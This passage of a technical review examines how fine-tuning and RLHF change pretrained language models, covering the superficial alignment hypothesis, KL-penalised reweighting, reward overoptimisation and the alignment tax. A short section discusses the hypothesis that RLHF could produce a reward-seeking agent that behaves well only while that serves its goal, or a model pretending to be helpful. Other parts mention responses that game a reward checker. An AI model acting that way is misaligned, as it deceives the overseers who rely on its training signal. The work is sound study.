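Lin and colleagues then wrote a 1,011-token prompt called URIAL, which contains general instructions and three example answers. In ratings mostly by GPT-4, the base model Mistral-7B scored 4.63 out of 5 with this prompt, compared with 4.44 for Mistral's own fine-tuned version. They still recommend fine-tuning for tasks such as coding and mathematics.

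Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, found a larger gap between prompted base models and fine-tuned ones on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations scored out of 10. With the URIAL prompt, Llama-2-70B scored 7.11, nearly matching its fine-tuned version at 7.20. But Llama-3-70B scored 6.40 against 8.74, and the base version of GPT-4 6.50 against 8.99. Perhaps developers had fine-tuned the later models much more extensively. The prompted models did worst on the second turn, and adding two-turn examples to the prompt closed only part of that gap.

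One of their findings supports the hypothesis. A Mistral base model with no examples in its prompt scored 6.61 on the first turn when it always chose the most probable token, with a penalty for repetition. The URIAL prompt raised the score only to 7.00. Much of the apparent inability to follow instructions may therefore come from sampling improbable tokens.

### Measuring the hypothesis in bits

Numbers of examples, parameters and prompt tokens are hard to compare with one another. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, convert all of them into the length of a computer program. In their framework, a task $T$ consists of a set of possible inputs, the probability of each, and a rule for scoring outputs. The complexity of the task at score $\delta$ is the length of the shortest program $P$ whose expected score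 is at least $\delta$:

$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\}$$

This resembles Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string, but it covers many inputs and tolerates errors. The conditional version lets the program read a model's weights $\theta$ without counting them towards its length:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

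A program that solves 90% of school maths problems from scratch would presumably be enormous, because it would have to understand English. A program with access to a language model's weights might only need to load the model and supply a good prompt. The difference in complexity is the information that the weights contain about the task. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that many useful tasks are complex on their own but become simple given a pretrained model.

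No algorithm can compute these minimum lengths, but any program that reaches the score gives an upper bound. Vergara-Browne and colleagues wrote theirs in Python and counted the script plus any file it needs, leaving out standard libraries. A program could do one of three things:

- It could contain a prompt and place it before each question.
- It could contain training examples and fine-tune the model on them before answering.
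- It could contain the finished weights of an adapter such as LoRA, usually at 16 bits per number.

They used the model itself to compress prompts and examples, so text that it already finds likely adds little to the program.

The experiments covered three open models: SmolLM3 3B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3 32B. Before adaptation, they scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%. Most of that program must be ordinary code, since the bare script takes up 3,704 bits for prompting and 2,832 bits for training on examples. A program of about 151 kilobytes raised the score to 78.4%, and much longer programs did little better.

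In English-to-French translation, 3,992 bits raised Olmo 3 7B's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. The models needed more information, slightly over 1.25 megabytes, to reach their best scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions such as writing only in lowercase. That is still tiny beside the 24 to 32 terabytes of text in the first stage of pretraining for the two smaller models. Shorter programs may also exist, which would strengthen the case for this view.

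However, the measure ignores how hard it is to find a short program. Morris and colleagues trained the 26 bytes in a run that sampled about 90,000 solutions.

### Before and after post-training

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared models at different points in training. With random weights, Olmo 3 7B never scored above 1.1% on GSM8K, whatever program they used. The pretrained checkpoint reached 67.6%, but needed a program of about 5 million bits (625 kilobytes). SmolLM3 needed 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of all its weights, to reach its best score. After post-training, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) made little difference. They conclude that pretraining makes high scores possible and that post-training greatly reduces the information needed to reach them.

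This is a useful account of what it means to bring out stored knowledge, but both models' post-training data included training material for GSM8K and IFEval, the two tasks in the main comparison. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the effect. To control for it, they repeated the comparison on translation and on e-SNLI, a task that involves judging whether one sentence follows from another. They publish the resulting curves without discussing them, and all the figures they quote for the effect come from GSM8K and IFEval.

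The comparison also covers midtraining. In the paper, "pretraining" means only the first training stage, so the post-trained checkpoints had gone through midtraining as well as fine-tuning. For SmolLM3, midtraining added 3.2 trillion tokens.

Post-training also raised the best score any program reached, from 58.4% to 82.8% for SmolLM3 on GSM8K. If post-training had only made stored abilities easier to reach, some program should have brought the pretrained checkpoint close to 82.8%. None of the programs tested did, though a better one may exist.

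### Gains that go beyond format

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, took the hypothesis to imply that fine-tuning should stop improving a model after a few examples. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, multi-step questions or instruction following. Throughout that range, accuracy rose as a power of the number of examples, so each tenfold increase multiplied accuracy by about the same factor.

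They then had GPT-4o classify the models' mistakes on maths and multi-step questions. Formatting errors largely levelled off after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew. In another test, they trained one copy of Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 maths problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of GSM8K and the maths copy solved 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o preferred the LIMA copy's responses 84.4% of the time and the maths copy's 0.24%. This seriously weakens the original evidence, which relied on the same kind of preference judgement.

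Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that their definition includes the target score for this reason. A model may need only a few hundred bytes to reach 70% but far more information to reach 90%, so continued gains do not refute the hypothesis. This answers the objection but makes the hypothesis weaker than the original claim that pretraining supplied almost everything. They also decline to say how short a program must be, or how high a score, for an adaptation to count as superficial, which makes the hypothesis difficult to refute.

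### Shallow changes that decide behaviour

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, defined "superficial" by where in the network a change occurs. A model's last layer is a matrix that converts its internal representation of the text into a score for each possible next token. They trained only this matrix in a Llama-2 base model to match the probabilities of the fine-tuned chat version. Any resulting gains required no change to how the base model processes the text.

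The new last layer eliminated toxic and harmful answers on their tests, just as full fine-tuning had. In the 13-billion-parameter model, it raised accuracy on GSM8K from 6.6% to 22.6%, while the chat version reached 32.4%. On TruthfulQA, a test of truthful and informative answers, it raised the score from 23% to 55%, while the chat version reached 71%. In one problem about a bakery, the altered model used the chat model's step-by-step layout and worked out the three costs correctly, but it added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894, while the chat model got the correct total of 694. Chen, Perin and colleagues conclude that reasoning and the use of context require deeper changes.

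Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no reason to limit superficial knowledge to what a single matrix can extract. When they applied the method to Olmo 3 7B, it produced programs that were neither short nor accurate. The matrix is large, with about 131 million entries in Llama-2-7B, so a shallow change can still need a lot of information. A tiny update can also be deep if it is spread across every layer.

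Neither depth nor length measures how much a change matters. Chen, Perin and colleagues started with a version of Llama-2-7b-chat that, after further fine-tuning, gave harmful answers to 96% of harmful requests, up from none. A simple linear correction to its output scores lowered the rate to 8% and barely affected its general knowledge. For a user, a model that refuses such requests is very different from one that complies, but switching between them may take little information. Task complexity can therefore be low even when fine-tuning completely changes what a model does with its knowledge.

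### Facts that pretraining never supplied

Mathematics, translation and instruction following mostly test skills, so the programs of Vergara-Browne and colleagues provide little evidence about factual knowledge. A program has to contain any fact that the weights lack and the model can't infer, so program length should grow with the number of such facts.

Raghavendra and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning can supply such facts. They collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama-3 8B's training data ends, and wrote two questions about each. One asked for the fact directly, such as which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. The other required a further step, such as naming that artist's father. They compared the base model with a copy first fine-tuned on older multi-step questions. The table shows the percentage of two-step questions each model answered correctly.

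| Model | No new information | After SFT on the events | With the event in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 12 | 37 | 34 |
| Copy tuned on multi-step questions | 27 | 55 | 71 |

Both models could use some of the new facts after SFT, so fine-tuning can add knowledge. On the direct questions, the base model's score rose from 8% to 65% and the tuned copy's from 32% to 81%. The two-step results are a better test because the direct questions were also the training prompts.

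Raghavendra and colleagues also conclude that training on reasoning helps a model absorb new facts. The two-step results give this little support, because SFT on the events raised the base model's score by 25 points and the reasoning-tuned copy's by 28. The copy had a larger advantage when the event was in the prompt, gaining 44 points while the base model gained 22. It also started from a higher score, although its earlier fine-tuning contained nothing about the events. That earlier training seems to have taught it to use information it already had, or to guess better, which is close to what the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts.

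## The view that KL-regularised training reweights the base distribution

In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, a response's probability at the optimum is its probability under the reference model, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward and rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one. The superficial alignment hypothesis has no comparable formula for how likely a tuned model is to give a particular answer. Researchers who treat the KL result as a guide to real training see fine-tuning as reweighting, in which the tuned model gives answers that the reference model could already give, but in new proportions.

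### From the objective to the formula

For a single prompt, the penalised objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The first sum is the expected reward and the second is KL(tuned‖reference). Fan finds the maximum with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, an extra variable that enforces the condition that the probabilities add up to one. Adding the term $\lambda(1-\sum_y \pi(y))$ and setting the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero gives

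$$r(y) - \beta\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) - \lambda = 0$$

and therefore

$$\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \frac{r(y)}{\beta} - 1 - \frac{\lambda}{\beta}$$

The last two terms are the same for every response, so after exponentiating they become a constant, which has to make the probabilities sum to one:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

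The objective is strictly concave, so this is its only maximum.

Suppose a question has three possible answers. A is wrong, and the reference model gives it with probability 0.70. B and C are right, with probabilities 0.25 and 0.05. The reward is 0 for A and 1 for B and C. At $\beta = 0.5$, the factor for a right answer is $e^2$, or about 7.39, so the weights are 0.70, 1.85 and 0.37. Dividing by their sum, 2.92, gives probabilities of 0.24, 0.63 and 0.13. The table shows the solution for several values of $\beta$.

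| β | A (wrong) | B (right) | C (right) | Average reward | KL to reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Approaching 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 1 | 1.20 |

B stays five times as likely as C throughout because they earn the same reward. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the probability of A also approaches zero and the KL approaches $\ln(1/0.30)$. At $\beta = 0.5$, the best model still gives the wrong answer 24% of the time. Its penalised score is 0.76 − 0.5 × 0.45, or about 0.54. A model that was always right would score at most 0.40 because it would be much further from the reference.

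Under the formula, a reward of 1 for success and a $\beta$ of about 0.16 raise the success rate on a problem from 2% to 90%, with a KL divergence of 3.2 nats from the base distribution.

The reference in RLHF is usually the model after SFT, so the formula preserves whatever SFT did. Suppose SFT had cut the probability of C from 0.05 to 0.001 and moved the difference to B. Reinforcement learning at $\beta = 0.5$ would then raise C only to about 0.0025, a twentieth of its probability in the base model, even though C is as good an answer as B. A small KL to the reference therefore does not guarantee that a model has stayed close to its base.

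An answer with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability whatever its reward. This rules out almost nothing, because the softmax function gives every token a positive probability. Extremely rare answers matter more in practice. If the reference model gives the right answer once in a million attempts, $\beta$ must fall to about 0.07 before the formula makes that answer as likely as all the wrong ones together.

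### The reference model as a prior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule. Bayes' rule turns a prior distribution into a posterior by multiplying each possibility's probability by how well that possibility fits new evidence. Here the pretrained model is the prior, and $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ measures the fit to the evidence. In the example, a reward of 1 multiplies the odds of B over A by 7.4 at $\beta = 0.5$ and by about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$.

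They also show that maximising the objective is the same as bringing the model close to this posterior. With the formula for $\pi^*$, the objective becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta\ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

and $Z$ does not depend on the model being trained. Statisticians call this kind of approximation variational inference.

On this view, the reward changes the relative odds of two answers only if it scores them differently. If raters can't tell a true answer from a false one and like both equally, the tuned model should give the two in the same ratio as the base model did. The reward adds information about preferences or correctness, and all other information comes from the base distribution.

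Without the penalty, the best model is one that only ever produces the highest-scoring responses. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and argue that it would be a problem even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, partly because a model's spread of answers carries information about its uncertainty. In the three-answer example, setting $\beta$ to exactly zero makes every split between B and C equally good, including one that never gives B. The 5:1 ratio survives only while there is some penalty, however small. (The loss of variety in real models has further causes.)

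They also argue that the KL penalty explains why RLHF works. In several earlier studies, reinforcement learning without the penalty led to repetitive or less fluent text, while methods that match a target distribution without reinforcement learning worked about as well as RLHF. This argument is weaker now that developers often train reasoning models without the penalty, and a run without it need not collapse if it stops long before the optimum.

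*Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) treats RLHF as a special case of distribution matching, in which developers specify a target distribution and then train a model to approximate it. Training can therefore go wrong because the target is bad or because the model fails to reach it. Korbak also found that using human feedback from the start of pretraining tended to work better than using it only in fine-tuning. In Bayesian terms, this means choosing a better prior instead of correcting a poor one with evidence.

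### RLHF as conditioning a predictive model

With a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, the optimal policy approaches the reference distribution conditioned on the answer being right as $\beta$ approaches zero. The probability of B given that the answer is B or C is 0.25/0.30, or 0.83, as in the table's last row.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, build a broader hypothesis on this idea. They suppose that pretraining produces a predictive model of the world, which infers the circumstances that could have produced the text so far and predicts what comes next. A prompt conditions such a model on some text having appeared. Their "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" is that RLHF also conditions the model, so that the tuned model still predicts text, but under a condition the reward selects, such as the speaker being a helpful expert. They call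 the hypothesis plausible but uncertain, because RLHF could instead produce an agent that pursues a high reward.

Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. First, a model that predicts human writing must contain some machinery for representing how people pursue goals. RLHF might repurpose this machinery to choose the model's own outputs and discard the rest of the predictor, since training no longer requires the model to predict text in general. Second, RLHF has to encode in the weights a condition that a prompt would supply as input. If the condition is complicated, it might be simpler to encode an agent that has a simple goal and works out during training what will earn a reward. Such an agent could behave well only while doing so served its goal.

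Even if the hypothesis is true, the reward may not determine what the model is conditioned on. Training for helpfulness could lead the model to predict a very helpful AI or an AI that is pretending to be helpful, since both would earn the same reward. Hubinger and colleagues also mention, as another possibility, a person who wants the rater's approval. A model that predicts such a person would repeat a user's mistake even if its weights held the correct fact, and the fact would appear to be missing in a test.

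Proponents of this view recommend a KL penalty, or mixing pretraining data into RLHF, to preserve the model's general predictive ability. They also suggest using the logarithm of a person's probability estimate as the reward, because rewards correspond to log-probabilities in the Bayesian reading. Bounding the reward would also help. If rewards can differ by at most 1, training can raise one answer's probability relative to another's by at most a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the weight on the KL penalty.

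Most of this is an argument about what training might produce, with little experimental evidence. One of the differences cited is that RLHF models often settle on one way of responding and neglect equally good ones, which counts against the simple version of the hypothesis.

### Reward gained per unit of KL

The formula sets the probability of every response to every prompt separately. A network can't do this, because the same weights produce all its answers, so a change that helps on one prompt also affects others. Neither the reward nor the penalty applies to prompts outside the training set, so the formula doesn't determine the model's behaviour on them. A model could keep a small KL divergence from its reference model on mathematics problems and still get worse at naming capital cities.

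Experiments show that reinforcement learning only loosely follows the formula, even on the training task. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how much a model really improves as it moves away from its starting point. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the large model's labels for pairs of responses. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked the score the large model gave it, which they called the gold reward.

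They compared PPO with best-of-$n$ sampling, which leaves the language model unchanged, draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The KL of best-of-$n$ from the original model is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, so choosing from 1,000 responses costs only about 5.9 nats. With both methods, the gold reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. This fall in the gold reward is called overoptimisation. With $d$ for the square root of the KL, the curves that fitted best were

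$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a' - b'\log d)$$

Here $a$, $b$, $a'$ and $b'$ are constants for a given proxy. The best-of-$n$ curve, chosen using data up to 6 nats, correctly predicted results up to 10 nats, where $n$ was 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data led to higher gold rewards.

PPO needed far more KL than best-of-$n$ to achieve the same improvement. At a given proxy reward, the two methods had fairly similar gold rewards, so most of PPO's extra KL must have come from changes that did little to improve either reward. The reweighted distribution, by definition, has the highest proxy reward possible for its KL. PPO's results were therefore far from this distribution, at least in these runs, nearly all of which had no explicit KL penalty.

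When Gao and colleagues added a penalty, the model achieved a higher proxy reward at each level of KL, as expected from the formula, but not a higher gold reward. The penalty had about the same effect on gold reward as stopping training early, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Early stopping may be a reasonable substitute for a penalty, as Hubinger and colleagues suggest, but the proof that training approximates a Bayesian posterior does not apply without the penalty.

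Gao and colleagues also found that a 6-billion-parameter language model gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, and that both peaked at almost the same KL. Hubinger and colleagues see this as possible support for the conditioning hypothesis, since a larger model should start with a better prior, but they concede that other hypotheses might predict the same result.

Methods without a separate reward model also overoptimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines the family of methods that includes DPO, using GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold reward. The reinforcement-learning curve fitted the results well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well.

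Korbak and colleagues listed the link between reward and the square root of KL among the patterns their account did not yet explain. The link follows from the formula if we also assume that rewards under the reference model are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. Reweighting then raises the average reward by $\sigma^2/\beta$ and produces a KL divergence of $\sigma^2/2\beta^2$ nats, so the gain is $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that no method can do better than this in an idealised model with normally distributed rewards.

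They also prove a second limit, which depends on the amount of preference data. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\,K\}}$$

Beyond some point, moving further from the reference helps only if the developers collect more comparisons, and each additional nat of divergence requires multiplying the number of comparisons by a constant factor. To test this, Aouad and colleagues trained proxy reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on $M$ comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, with $M$ between 600 and 300,000. The best gold reward on new prompts closely followed the square root of $\log M$, which explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels had no noise. However, $\log M$ without the square root fitted nearly as well, and for the smallest proxy the difference was not statistically significant.

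Aouad and colleagues used the same exponential formula to select or reweight responses from a fixed model, and did not train a language model on the reward. Their results show how well the reweighted distribution would perform if training could reach it. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that PPO needs a much larger KL divergence to perform as well.

In all these experiments, another model's preferences define success, so overoptimisation is not direct evidence that a model has lost knowledge.

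### When a small KL allows a huge reward error

Developers use a KL penalty partly to limit the damage from a faulty reward model. Keeping the model close to the reference model should keep its responses similar to those the reward model was trained on. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this protection can fail if the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential as the error grows.

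Suppose the probability that a reference response scores above $t$ is $1/t^3$, and that very high scores are errors. A response scoring above 1,000 then has a probability of one in a billion. A tuned model that produced such responses 1% of the time, and otherwise behaved like the reference, would raise its average reward by at least about 10 for a KL of only 0.15 nats. If it instead produced responses scoring above a million once in 100,000 attempts, the average would still rise by at least about 10, but the KL would be only about 0.0003 nats. In almost every conversation, this model would be exactly as useful as the reference.

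The same method requires a large KL divergence when the score distribution has a light tail. If the probability of scoring above $t$ were $e^{-t}$, each of these changes would require about 10 nats.

In the formula, a heavy-tailed reward makes the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ under the reference model infinite for every positive $\beta$, so $Z$ is infinite and the reweighted distribution does not exist. Fan avoids this by assuming that rewards have an upper limit. A real model with a maximum response length has finitely many possible outputs, so its rewards are bounded, but their distribution can still be effectively heavy-tailed over the relevant range.

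The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, did not seem to have this problem. Scores for random text and for ordinary chatbot responses mostly looked light-tailed, though the larger model's scores for random text were ambiguous. Kwa and colleagues also searched for strings of tokens that would earn unusually high scores from the larger model. Using the best string 1% of the time would have raised the KL divergence by over 13 nats and the average reward by less than 0.03. A stronger search might find worse failures.

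Kwa and colleagues also prove that true quality keeps rising as the KL penalty weakens if the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. This seems to conflict with the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on quality, for instance because the features that fool a reward model also make a response worse. They conclude that the KL penalty can't by itself explain why RLHF has worked.

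RLVR's right-or-wrong rewards can't be heavy-tailed, because they never exceed 1. A checker can still reward bad responses, such as a program that passes the tests without solving the problem, and the formula will then make those responses more likely.

### How training code computes the penalty

Computing the KL exactly would require summing over every possible response, so training code estimates it from sampled responses. Two common estimates for a sampled response are K1, $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and K3, $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi - 1$. Both equal the exact KL on average, but K3 varies less from sample to sample.

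Tang and Munos (2025) point out in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that differentiating a correct estimate of the KL divergence does not necessarily produce a correct gradient. A change in the weights affects both the value of the estimate for a given response and the chance of sampling that response. If a developer adds the estimate to the loss, automatic differentiation captures only the first effect. For K1, the resulting gradient is zero on average, so the penalty only adds noise. For K3, the version GRPO popularised, it is the gradient of the forward KL, KL(reference‖tuned), instead of the reverse KL that the developer intended.

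Forward KL leads to a different solution:

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\lambda - r(y)}$$

where $\lambda$ again makes the probabilities add up to one. In the three-answer example at $\beta = 0.5$, it gives about 0.29, 0.59 and 0.12, which is close to the intended 0.24, 0.63 and 0.13. At $\beta = 0.1$, the wrong answer A keeps a probability of about 0.07, compared with 0.0001 under reverse KL. Forward KL protects low-reward answers much more strongly, which would preserve rare correct facts that the reward undervalues as well as mistakes. Real code computes K3 token by token on text that the tuned model has written, so it doesn't exactly minimise forward KL over whole responses either.

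The error made little difference when Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems with a small $\beta$. Training with K3 in the loss achieved similar rewards to training with a correct gradient at each level of KL, probably because forward and reverse KL are nearly equal when two distributions are close. The difference was large when they trained the 8-billion model to match a 70-billion one, because the two models' distributions were much further apart at the start. Training with K3 in the loss barely reduced the KL between them.

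*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared four versions of the penalty on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, again with mathematics problems. Subtracting K1 from the reward, as PPO-based RLHF usually does, gives a correct gradient, and training was stable. Training was also stable with K3 in the loss. K1 in the loss made some runs unstable, and K3 in the reward caused partial or complete collapse.

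The two stable versions led to different results on other subjects. At $\beta = 0.05$, Qwen trained with K1 in the reward outscored Qwen trained with K3 in the loss by an average of 19%, in relative terms, on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, and by 6% on mathematics. For Llama, the advantage was about 4% on the science questions and 16% on mathematics. A result that experimenters attribute to "the KL penalty" may therefore depend on which version their code used.

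### Where the penalty remains useful

Limiting the damage from a faulty reward is a much weaker reason to use a penalty when a program checks the answers, which may be one reason developers often leave out the penalty when they train models to reason. In the experiments of Shah and colleagues, models trained with a stronger penalty (a larger $\beta$) also scored lower on both mathematics and the science questions.

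Shah and colleagues did find the penalty useful in asynchronous training, where developers save time by updating the model on responses from an older version of it. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Countdown, a number puzzle, with responses up to 5, 10 or 20 updates out of date. Training was unstable without a penalty, but adding either K1 to the reward or K3 to the loss kept it stable, with a $\beta$ of only 0.005. They note that regularly replacing the reference with a more recent copy of the model can close the gap between training with and without a penalty. But KL is then measured from the newer copy, so after several replacements the model can be far from its original distribution while its measured KL is still small.

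When developers drop the KL penalty, the formula no longer describes the optimum. Any distribution over correct answers is then optimal, and whether the model keeps the base model's proportions depends on where training starts, which responses it samples and when it stops. PPO restrains each update by clipping it, and Gao and colleagues found that this makes the KL from the starting model grow much more slowly. But clipping restrains the model relative to a recent version of itself, so it slows the drift from the starting model without capping it.

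## The view that fine-tuning erodes pretrained abilities

Fine-tuning can make a model worse at things it could do before, and some researchers think this is because it overwrites what the model learned in pretraining. Experiments have found large losses after narrow fine-tuning and after training on new facts. Released models seem to lose much less, mostly on questions about culture and general knowledge, and part of that loss only reflects a change in how they format their answers.

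### How new training damages old abilities

Neural networks often get worse at one task when they train on another, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. It happens because a model's abilities share weights. Let $L_{\text{new}}$ be the loss on the fine-tuning data and $L_{\text{old}}$ the loss on something the model could already do. A training step with learning rate $\eta$ moves the weights by $-\eta\nabla L_{\text{new}}$, which changes the old loss by about

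$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{old}}\cdot\nabla L_{\text{new}}$$

A fine-tuning step lowers the old loss if the gradients of the old and new losses point in similar directions, and raises it if they point in opposite directions. The new loss contains no term for the old ability, so the step does not depend on its effect on that ability.

Pretraining mostly avoids this problem by mixing subjects. If a batch of legal documents makes a model slightly worse at French, later batches that contain French will correct this. Fine-tuning on a single task provides no such correction. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) explain that each further step on the new data is less likely to also suit the old data. They also warn that LoRA doesn't prevent forgetting. It trains few parameters,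 but the product of its small matrices changes every entry of the large matrices they modify.

### The alignment tax in InstructGPT

When OpenAI trained InstructGPT in 2022, the model got worse on several standard language tests. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax", the loss of other abilities that comes with training a model to follow people's preferences. The table shows their results for the 175-billion-parameter models. SQuADv2 and DROP test how well a model answers questions about a passage, based on how many words its answer shares with the expected one. HellaSwag tests whether it can pick the most sensible continuation of a text, and BLEU scores the translations.

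| Test | Examples in prompt | GPT-3 | After SFT | After PPO | After PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | No | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuADv2 | Yes | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | No | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP | Yes | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag | No | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| HellaSwag | Yes | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English | No | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
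| French to English | Yes | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

With examples in the prompt, the PPO model scored about 18 points lower than GPT-3 on SQuADv2, 13 on translation, 7 on DROP and 3 on HellaSwag. To reverse this, Ouyang and colleagues mixed pretraining text into the reinforcement learning. They called the method PPO-ptx, and its objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\ln\pi(z)\big]$$

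The first part of the objective is the usual reward with a KL penalty. The second is the log-probability of pretraining documents $z$, weighted by $\gamma$, so the gradient now includes a term for abilities learned in pretraining. Setting $\gamma$ to 27.8 worked well at every model size, and contractors liked the resulting models about as much as those trained without the extra term.

PPO-ptx more than recovered the loss on HellaSwag and, with examples in the prompt, fully recovered the loss on SQuADv2. Its translation scores remained 3 to 5 points below GPT-3's. On DROP, it remained 2 points below GPT-3 with examples and 12 points below without them.

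Increasing the KL penalty did not work as a substitute. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, raising $\beta$ to 2, 100 times the default, greatly reduced the reward but did not restore performance on DROP and SQuADv2. The penalty in that test measured distance from GPT-3 itself. It probably failed because it applies only to responses to the training prompts, which came from OpenAI's customers and included few tasks like DROP or SQuADv2.

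The DROP results also depended heavily on the prompt. Without examples, the SFT model scored 12 points below GPT-3. With four worked examples, it scored slightly above GPT-3, so it could still do the task. Perhaps it gave longer, more conversational answers when it had no examples of short ones. Prompting can't explain all the losses, since the PPO model scored below GPT-3 with or without examples. None of the four tests requires recalling obscure facts, so they are better evidence about lost skills than about lost knowledge.

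### Averaging the weights before and after RLHF

In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023; not the group that wrote the URIAL prompt) examined how the tax grows during training. They fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B on conversations (SFT), then trained it to maximize a reward for helpful and harmless answers. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension scores kept falling, while common-sense scores rose at first and then fell. These losses are measured against the model after SFT, so they exclude any damage from SFT itself.

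They then compared ways to limit the losses, including stopping early, penalising changes to the weights and using LoRA. All of them reduced the tax, but they also reduced the reward. With PPO, Lin and colleagues tried KL penalties of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. A larger penalty prevented some of the forgetting, but a much simpler method achieved a better trade-off. It averages the weights of the models before and after RLHF:

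$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{before}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

Developers can do this after training has finished and try several values of $\alpha$ without training again.

Lin and colleagues explain the result with a simplified model in which two classifiers each rely on several weak features, and each feature fails with some probability. An averaged classifier uses both sets of features, which are less likely to all fail together. Averaging helps only if the tasks are similar enough that each classifier's features are useful for the other's task, and it helps more when the classifiers use different features. In a language model, the early layers probably represent information that most tasks need, such as word meanings, so averaging those layers should help most.

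An experiment supported this prediction. Averaging only the first eight of OpenLLaMA's 26 layers improved both the reward and the test scores. Using different averaging proportions for the early, middle and late layers of Zephyr-7B-β, a model trained with DPO, raised its win rate in comparisons judged by GPT-4 from 8.1% to 9.3% and its reading-comprehension score from 37.5 to 38.9. Some of the alignment tax is therefore avoidable, though the theory concerns classifiers far simpler than a language model.

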